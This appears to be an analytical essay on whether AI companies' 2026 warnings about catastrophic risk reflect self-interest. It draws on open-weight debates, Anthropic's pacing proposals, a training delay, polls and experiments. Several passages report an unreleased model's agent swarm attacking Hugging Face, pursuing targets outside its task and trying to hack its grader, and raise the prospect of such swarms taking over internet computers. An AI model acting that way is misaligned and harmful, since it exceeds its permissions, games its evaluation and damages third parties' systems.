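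In late July, Nvidia published an open letter with Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first tweet, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). The signatories argued that open models increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since hackers can break into them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report from a Chinese financial news site, they wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against illegal distillation.

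Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied in his own open letter that he had "never advocated" banning open-weight models, and called them a "public good." But he argued that they were unusually easy to misuse, that nobody could withdraw them after release, and that they helped China get around limits on its hardware. He asked for tighter chip controls, tougher action against distillation and mandatory safety tests for advanced models.

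Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good. Whether that is fair depends partly on the tests. Open and closed models could compete on equal terms if a test measured how much a model helps someone build a weapon. But an open model would have great difficulty passing a test that required safeguards no user could remove, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Amodei could therefore sincerely oppose a ban on open models while supporting a rule with much the same effect.

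China Daily argued that open models can help security. After an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigators asked several closed models for help. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the investigators finished it with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The case shows that a model without strict safeguards can help defenders, though it can also help attackers.

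### Commercial interests on both sides

Anthropic had not released any open-weight models and could lose customers to free ones. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But the companies that signed the Nvidia letter had money at stake too. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud companies and venture funds. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and a customer who gets the model for free has more money left for chips.

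Nearly 200 startups separately warned the White House that restricting Chinese models would cripple hundreds of American AI businesses. The startups had an obvious interest in keeping their costs down, but they also knew better than officials how much a restriction would cost them. They could be the best source on that question and still be a poor source on other parts of the dispute.

OpenAI and Google signed the Nvidia letter within days, though both sell closed models. TechRadar reported OpenAI's change of position in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Signing did not oblige either company to give away its best model, and staying off the list had become embarrassing, so signing may have been less against their interests than it looks.

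### The September call to slow down

At almost the same time, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter, according to coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

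Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, so it could improve faster than people's ability to control it. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

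His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

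Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger." He wanted to keep chip export controls and crack down on distillation, and he predicted these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

A sincere person could have reached this combination, although it invited suspicion. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He later estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans slowed down by a year or more and China did not, they would lose their lead. Someone who feared both uncontrolled AI and Chinese dominance would therefore want either an agreement with China or a way to slow it down. Amodei's request for measures against China is weak evidence of his motive, because an executive who only wanted to hurt his competitors would have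 made the same request.

The argument has weaknesses unrelated to motive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

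Amodei knew that people had accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. He still wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This may have reassured investors, but it made his offer to slow down less convincing, because it implied that he expected to lose nothing by it.

### Replies from rivals, the White House and China

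Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right." Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Their support counts against the narrowest version of the capture charge, that Amodei wanted rules to help Anthropic alone, because his rivals would have had reason to object to such rules. It does not count against the broader charge that all the leading companies would gain by competing less. Firms that agree to slow down together can resemble a cartel, which is one reason Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support.

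David Sacks wrote that people should stop pretending the motive was "purely altruistic." The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, one of his podcast co-hosts, accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trump went further in his "hoax" posts, denying the danger itself. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Effective altruism is a charitable movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

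The administration's actions were less dismissive. Later in September, it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord on superintelligence also called for steps like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. In July, the administration had sided with Anthropic on distillation. Officials accepted the company's claims when those claims supported action against China but rejected them when they supported limits on American companies, so their view of Anthropic's honesty may have depended on what it was asking for.

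In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump and argued that a slowdown would help China. Chinese officials and state media had almost the opposite complaint, that Amodei was trying to hold China back. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition."

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Global Times, another state newspaper, made the most detailed case against Anthropic's motives. The essay had appeared the day after news of the company's plan to sell shares. Anthropic had also committed to buying computing power, including more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years, $45 billion from Nscale and $35 billion from Lambda. The newspaper argued that a company that believed in slowing down would behave differently.

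The purchases are a fair but partial objection. Anthropic needs computing power to serve its existing customers and to do safety research, and it could not easily cancel ten-year contracts just because its chief executive had become more worried. It had also described temporary changes to its pace at the start of September. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the changes a good first step but wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

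Earlier that week, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) had cited Western news coverage to support its suspicion. It quoted a passage from The Atlantic in which skeptics see the warnings as an elaborate marketing pitch, and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, see a ploy by established companies. The Atlantic was describing critics' views, but a reader of the Chinese article could easily have thought the magazine shared them.

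### Doubt among Chinese researchers

Chinese AI researchers are especially useful to examine because they understand the technology and are also targets of the measures Amodei wants. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that went viral the day after Amodei's essay. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters sympathetic to Liu called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist.

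Zhang, whose subtitle refers to the boy who cried wolf, thinks the Chinese group in closest contact with American AI researchers is starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology is their only motive. This is the clearest sign in either episode that doubt about a measure is spreading to a warning about AI itself. But commenters on a DeepSeek researcher's blog are not typical even of Chinese engineers, and nobody asked them what they believed before Anthropic began campaigning for export controls.

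Liu himself still believed that AI was dangerous. He expected it to match him at his own specialty within a year, and he feared a future in which a few companies controlled most resources. He distrusted Anthropic partly because he thought the technology would be very powerful.

Lin (2026) reports in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that other Chinese developers dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy, and that people in China consider the fear of losing control purely American. Competition gives these developers a reason to see the alarm as hypocritical, just as it gives Anthropic a reason to worry about China. Without interviews from before the dispute, we can't tell how much of their disbelief came from Amodei's policies.

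### Who promoted the "influence campaign" charge

After Coxon's resignation, many people on Twitter accused those who warned about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the accusation, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

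All nine lines of attack existed before September but became much more common just after the resignation. Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an advocacy group connected to the industry. Some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

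Johnston's findings show that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped spread the charge. They do not show that anyone coordinated it, because a resignation that got 173 million views would have provoked many people to respond at once. He also chose accounts that were already promoting the accusation, so he can't tell from his data what share of all criticism came from the industry. Johnston founded the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, and has a side in the dispute. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

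The critics' ties do not make them wrong, any more than Amodei's shares in Anthropic make him wrong. But a reader who saw hundreds of accounts call the warnings a "psyop" might have assumed that hundreds of people had reached that view independently, when many of them shared an employer, a funder or a political ally.

### Motive and danger in eight articles

Johnston studied tweets, not news coverage of the warnings. The eight English-language pieces in the table are all from the second half of 2026 and concern AI companies' warnings, the rivalry with China or both. Besides the four already discussed, they are a column in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026); a commentary by Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*; a CBS News report, *U.S. and China must get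 over mutual distrust on AI development*; and a feature by Stokel-Walker (2026), *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The pieces were hand-picked and are not meant to represent the press.

| Piece | Doubt about the companies' motive | Doubt about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Masnick | Strong: Anthropic wants to cripple open models | Some: the government was "freaking out over nothing" about Fable 5 |
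| China Daily | Strong: Anthropic is protecting a closed business model | Some: open models can make security stronger |
| Global Times, September 14 | Strong: commercial interests drive the measures against China | Some: companies exaggerate, but long-term risks are serious |
| The Straits Times | Some: "pace the frontier" is a hollow phrase | Some: extinction is doubtful, but other threats are real |
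| Stokel-Walker | Strong: the labs have a conflict of interest | Little: AI safety is also a "real-life worry" |
| Bauschard | Little: the problem is Amodei's reasoning about China | Little |
| Hyams | Little: the problem is the race itself | Little |
| CBS News | Little: the problem is distrust between two countries | Little: the race could drive humanity "off a cliff" |

None of the eight pieces, including the two from Chinese state media, dismisses every danger from AI. Those that doubt the companies' motive tend to be more skeptical of the danger. Doubt about the motive may have led to doubt about the danger, or writers who already thought the danger was exaggerated may have looked for a motive to explain the exaggeration. Stokel-Walker's feature shows that one doubt can also occur without the other.

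The writers have interests too. Hyams sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI regulation. The Chinese newspapers belong to the state, and the measures they criticize would hurt Chinese companies.

### Does self-interest explain the warnings?

Critics usually say that a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product either to advertise it or to help bring about rules that hurt competitors. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make both arguments. They call the alarm "sophisticated marketing hype," because saying that a technology could destroy civilization implies that it is immensely powerful. They add that public fear diverts attention from present harms and gives companies more influence over regulation.

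Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke a similar argument into steps. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, amid talk of extinction, but they found no evidence that the talk had caused the growth. A simpler explanation was that ChatGPT could have both attracted investors and alarmed people. They also noted that many academics and others who did not share the executives' interests had signed a well-known statement on extinction risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

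If fear sold AI, we would expect most companies that profit from AI to spread that fear. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* examined what the heads of the largest technology companies had said up to late 2024. Musk was the only current leader among them who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it was overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI.

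The same article describes how some warnings became milder as the companies grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

This is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger for profit, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Nvidia and Meta have different businesses from Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so we should expect the three companies to say different things even if they all care only about money. A chipmaker gains when more companies build AI, while a leading lab might gain when fewer do.

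Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that strict rules would slow the leading AI companies less than their competitors. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on safety tests. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while a startup with $100 million would spend half. The large company might sincerely want the tests and still benefit if the startup gives up.

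Lawmakers could avoid much of this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Amodei's November essay proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would affect the leaders first. But if it held them back equally, it could also preserve their ranking, and it might stop a newcomer from overtaking them with a sudden advance. To distinguish concern for safety from market protection, we would want to know whether Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to it but not to its weaker rivals.

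Altman's 2015 warning came before he had an AI company to protect. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic and a decade before Kimi K3. Competition from Chinese open models therefore can't explain why either man first became worried, though it could explain why Anthropic emphasized distillation so heavily in 2026 or why its proposals favor closed models.

Supporters of the marketing theory sometimes apply it to whatever executives say. Amodei's essays begin with cures for diseases and rapid economic growth, which annoys some people who share his fears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If both the promises and the warnings count as advertising, no statement by an executive could count against the theory.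 The only evidence against it would be an action that a company interested only in profit would avoid.

### The November training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

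*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Customers could leave for a rival with a better model during the delay, and some might not come back.

The delay may still do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and its own researchers can keep improving their methods. But the strength of a costly signal depends on how much the company gives up, not on how much time the world gains. A baker who closes his shop for a week over a suspected case of food poisoning loses a week's income, even if the town buys almost as much bread elsewhere. Similarly, Anthropic could lose a lot of money while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. If the delay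 set Anthropic back only a few days, however, it would be a weak signal.

The company may also have gained from the delay. Amodei explains in his own essay that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes attract customers and good publicity. These benefits offset some of what a company loses by delaying, which gives an insincere company more reason to delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and that a sincere company in its position would delay training 60% of the time. If an opportunist would delay 30% of the time, the delay should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to 67%. If the publicity is valuable enough that an opportunist would delay 50% of the time, her confidence should rise only to 55%.

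The timing supports either reading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic debuted on the stock market on November 19, after raising $81 billion. It announced the delay 11 days later, when the news could no longer reduce the amount it had raised. But it now had public shareholders who could punish it for falling behind, and Amodei's fortune depended on the share price.

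Global Times argued in September that Anthropic's behavior would change if it believed its own warnings. The delay and the transfer of staff are such changes, so critics who made that argument should now be at least somewhat less suspicious. Both are still small compared with the company's spending on computing power, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. The embedded evaluators now working with the company could check its earlier training plans and report what it did with the extra weeks.

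## What polls and experiments show about belief in catastrophic AI risk

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. During September, critics of Anthropic were telling Americans that AI companies had commercial reasons to warn of catastrophe, and the president was calling the danger a hoax.

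Most people in this poll who distrusted the companies did not dismiss the danger, contrary to what the simplest form of the erosion argument predicts.

### How far distrust and concern must overlap

In the poll, 74% of respondents distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if the 26% who didn't distrust the leaders were all concerned, the other 47% who were concerned must have been distrustful. So at least 47% of respondents were both concerned and distrustful, which means at least 47 of every 74 distrustful respondents (about 64%) were concerned.

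The true overlap could be much larger. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlaps, and the overlap expected if distrust and concern were unrelated.

| Link between distrust and concern | Concerned, among the 74% who distrust AI leaders | Concerned, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people are as unconcerned as the totals allow | 64% | 100% |
| No link | 73% | 73% |
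| Distrustful people are as concerned as the totals allow | 99% | 0% |

(Everyone else includes the 2% who gave no opinion about AI leaders.)

Someone who accepts the erosion argument would expect the first row, and the last row is close to the opposite. The published totals are consistent with all three rows. Quinnipiac could settle the matter by publishing the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other.

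Sampling error makes little difference. If the true figures for concern and distrust were each three points lower, at least 58% of distrustful people would still be concerned. But among the 45% of respondents who had no trust at all in AI leaders, the totals show only that at least 40% were concerned. It is possible, though unlikely, that none of this group were "very concerned."

This limits how much damage distrust can have done, but does not rule out some. Suppose 85% of people who distrust the companies would be concerned if they trusted them, but only 75% are. Most would still be concerned, but distrust would have changed the minds of one in ten. To find such an effect, researchers would have to compare these people with similar people who had not become distrustful.

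The trust question also groups together people who distrust AI executives for very different reasons. Some may think the executives exaggerate the danger to sell their products, and these people will discount the warnings. Others may think the executives are recklessly building something that could kill people, and may take the same warnings as an admission that they are doing so.

Many people may also have formed their beliefs independently of AI companies. In an Associated Press interview carried in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, talked about the film *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody," and said that people relate to it. People whose worry comes from a film or a scientist have no reason to give it up when they learn that an AI company has a product to sell.

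Some people seem to believe AI executives' warnings without trusting the executives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that three quarters of respondents distrusted those leaders. The two polls questioned different people, but Britain showed a similar pattern in 2013, when more people believed that Assad's troops had used chemical weapons than trusted their own government to investigate.

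### Why distrust can increase support for rules

The same arithmetic shows that at least 81% of the people who distrusted AI leaders supported independent safety standards. This makes sense, since someone who trusted the companies to test their own products would see less need for outside testing. The word "independent" may also have raised support. Someone who fears regulatory capture could easily support standards set by outsiders but oppose the same standards if Anthropic had drafted them.

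Support for standards doesn't require a belief in extinction, either. At least 13% of respondents, about half of those who didn't say they were concerned about human survival, still supported them. They may have had other dangers in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

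In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% wanted somewhat more and 4% wanted less. Opinion was much more divided on whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, with 31% in favor, 40% against and 30% unsure. Someone who comes to suspect the federal government's motives could therefore prefer that states regulate AI, without wanting any less regulation.

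Distrust of the government is more relevant to a pretextual ban than distrust of companies. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported by Fortune, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Given these totals, at least about 70% of those who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI must also have considered this government role extremely or very important.

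Disapproval of Trump is a poor measure of whether people saw security claims as pretexts, though, because many may have thought he was doing too little. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want." Learning that officials had once banned a Chinese model to help American firms would probably not make her less worried about AI.

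The October poll also suggests why an official might be tempted to use a pretext. Just under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, while 80% said the same about human control. A measure meant to hold back Chinese companies would therefore be more popular if officials presented it as a way to keep AI safe.

### Changes in opinion over time

If people were losing their belief in the danger, polls that repeated the same question should have shown a decline. Small differences in wording can create a false decline. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in March. In September, 73% were concerned about human survival specifically, while respondents in March could have been thinking only of their jobs. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that concern had dropped by seven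 points.

The table includes only questions that pollsters asked more than once. The questions that aren't Quinnipiac's come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Opinion | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
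| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac | 69% in April 2025, 74% in March 2026 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65% in February–March 2026, 68% in June–July 2026 |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | Annenberg | 42% in February–March 2026, 39% in June–July 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% in 2023, 61% in September 2026 |
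| Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% in 2023, 44% in September 2026 |

None of these opinions became clearly less common. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, while the government was selling exceptions to its chip controls and threatening Anthropic. It then barely changed before September, despite the order against Fable 5, the dispute over Chinese models and Trump's hoax posts. But harm in daily life is very different from catastrophe, and a person could stop believing in one without changing her mind about the other.

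The two Annenberg surveys come closest to the comparison needed to test the erosion argument, because 1,241 people answered both. The second survey began on June 16, four days after the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's best models offline. Among the people who answered both, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). So if the order made some people less interested in regulation, at least about as many others must have become more interested.

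These surveys could detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. But Annenberg did not repeat any question about catastrophe, and most respondents may never have heard of the order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also broke out during the first survey, so the results can't show opinion before and after it.

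YouGov's question is the most relevant because it measures concern that AI will wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% in a much smaller sample (YouGov, 2023). Concern rose again after March 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

Nearly all the long-term change seems to have been among liberals, whose concern rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. Concern among conservatives fell by 1 point over the same period. The erosion argument is more plausible for conservatives, since Trump, Vance and Sacks had all publicly questioned the companies' motives. Conservatives' concern did not collapse, but suspicion may have kept it from rising as it did among liberals. A poll can't show whether it would have risen without that suspicion.

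Conservatives may also have followed Trump out of loyalty, without thinking about anyone's motives, as Republicans may have done over TikTok. Or the explanation may lie with liberals, who might have become more worried because they didn't trust this administration to deal with AI. YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The political divide may be fairly new. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarized issue, although 48.6% considered it very or extremely risky for society. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious," according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Wisconsin survey did find that the parties differed in how much they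 trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a university scientist with no stake in AI may seem more disinterested to some people than to others.

Other polls from 2026 point to widespread worry. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that Americans had become more concerned about AI in daily life over the years, and that concern was still rising among young adults. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The October poll in Fortune found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. The CBS and Fortune figures each cover a single moment, so on their own they can't show whether worry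 was rising or falling.

British opinion has moved in the same direction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had been asking for six years. That year, senior figures in the field, including company heads, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The rise is consistent with people believing the warnings, but ChatGPT also drew wide public attention that year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further increase in worry around the time of the September 2026 warnings.

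### Concern is not the same as belief

People who say they are concerned about extinction may not think it is likely. *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, includes the objection that YouGov's wording is ambiguous. Some respondents might factor in how likely they think extinction is, while others might say they are "very concerned" only because it would be terrible, even if they put the chance at one in a million.

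Polls get much lower numbers when they ask whether an AI catastrophe is likely than when they ask whether people are concerned about one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from May 29 to June 3 said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The gap is partly due to wording, since people can worry about a threat they consider unlikely.

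Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue, and about 2% thought extinction was likely and did name it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than everyone else to treat AI as a top issue (roughly 7% compared with about 5%).

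If belief in extinction risk has so little influence on people's political priorities, losing that belief might not change their priorities much, which would weaken the erosion argument. But a belief that people haven't thought through may also be easier to dislodge, so the high numbers in the polls could fall quickly after a scandal that made AI warnings look like a trick.

### Experiments on AI warnings

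Researchers running an experiment decide at random who sees a warning, so they can separate its effect from that of other news, which polls can't do.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick out interesting results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

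The researchers were testing a common accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Luccioni and LaCroix made a version of this argument when they described the alarm as marketing hype. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Some participants were British, according to the university research program DIZH, so the result is not based only on Americans.

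The study weakens the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to distract the public from problems such as biased software, because headlines about extinction did not make people forget those problems. The warnings might still distract lawmakers, who have limited time and can't pass every bill, but the experiments did not test that.

The result also suggests why distrust and fear can rise together. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post that quotes the study, argues that people with one worry about AI usually have others. If so, many people may dislike AI in general, including its makers, its effect on jobs and the possibility of extinction. Telling them that an AI company is greedy would fit what they already think and give them little reason to worry less.

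Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that people respond to catastrophic headlines. Because the experiments did not vary the perceived motive behind a warning, they do not show how much less people would respond if they thought the source stood to profit.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a warning from people with an obvious stake in persuading their audience. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026, 89 of the attendees at a Harvard event about the book answered the same survey before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session.

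Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. These results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, because people who attend such an event are unusually interested in the subject. The survey also had no comparison group, and attendees may have wanted to please their hosts. Since they all heard the same speakers, the survey can't show whether Soares's interest in selling a book made him less persuasive.

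One experiment did vary the author of a warning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. These were a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy that focused on other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

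This design can show which passage was most persuasive but not which author was. If readers responded more to Russell than to Joy, they might have respected Russell more, or found his argument better or more relevant to AI. This wasn't a flaw in the study, because the researchers wanted to know how experts reacted to different arguments. To measure the effect of the author, they would have needed to give everyone the same passage and change only the name and description above it.

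### How to test the effect of a pretext

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people a pretextual restriction and then measures their belief in catastrophic AI risk. The research on politicians, false alarms and TikTok covers parts of the argument, but none of it tests whether people who suspect a government of a commercial motive become more doubtful of a scientist's warning about AI.

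In such an experiment, participants could read a news story about a government that bans foreign AI models, citing a security flaw. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that officials had discussed the flaw for months before acting. The other half would read leaked emails in which the officials discussed only how much the ban would help domestic sellers. In both versions, independent engineers would later confirm that the flaw was real. The two groups would then have the same information about the danger but different views of the motive.

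Next, the researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. Three groups would read the same short warning that people could lose control of advanced AI, but each would see it attributed to a different source: an official from that government, the head of a domestic AI company that gained from the ban, or a university scientist who took no money from either. The fourth group would read no warning. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next 30 years.

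Two stories and four versions of the warning would make eight groups. The table shows one possible result, with invented average estimates for each group.

| Story | No warning | Warning from an official | Warning from a company head | Warning from an independent scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ban | 10% | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Pretextual ban | 10% | 11% | 12% | 18% |

We would measure each source's credibility by comparing its warning with the first column. The official's warning adds 6 points after the sincere ban but only 1 after the pretextual one, so he has lost most of his credibility. The company head's warning adds 4 points after the sincere ban and 2 after the pretextual one, so some of the doubt has spread to her. The scientist's warning adds 8 points after either ban.

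If this were the real result, a government's pretext would damage the credibility of the government and its commercial allies but not that of independent scientists. The erosion argument would have much more support if the scientist's warning added only 3 points after the pretextual ban. A fall in the first column, say from 10% to 7%, would be even more worrying, because the story would have weakened people's existing belief before they received any warning.

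Question order would matter, as it did in Bless and Schwarz's experiment on political scandal, so researchers should ask about catastrophe first and only later ask participants why they think the government banned the models. The later question is still necessary because if readers of the leaked emails didn't see a pretext, the experiment would have failed to create the suspicion it was meant to study.

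Participants should also say whether they support the ban and whether they want independent safety tests for all advanced models. In the polls, distrust of companies and support for standards are both common. The experiment could show whether a pretext makes people reject one suspicious measure, reject all regulation or ask for a more trustworthy regulator.

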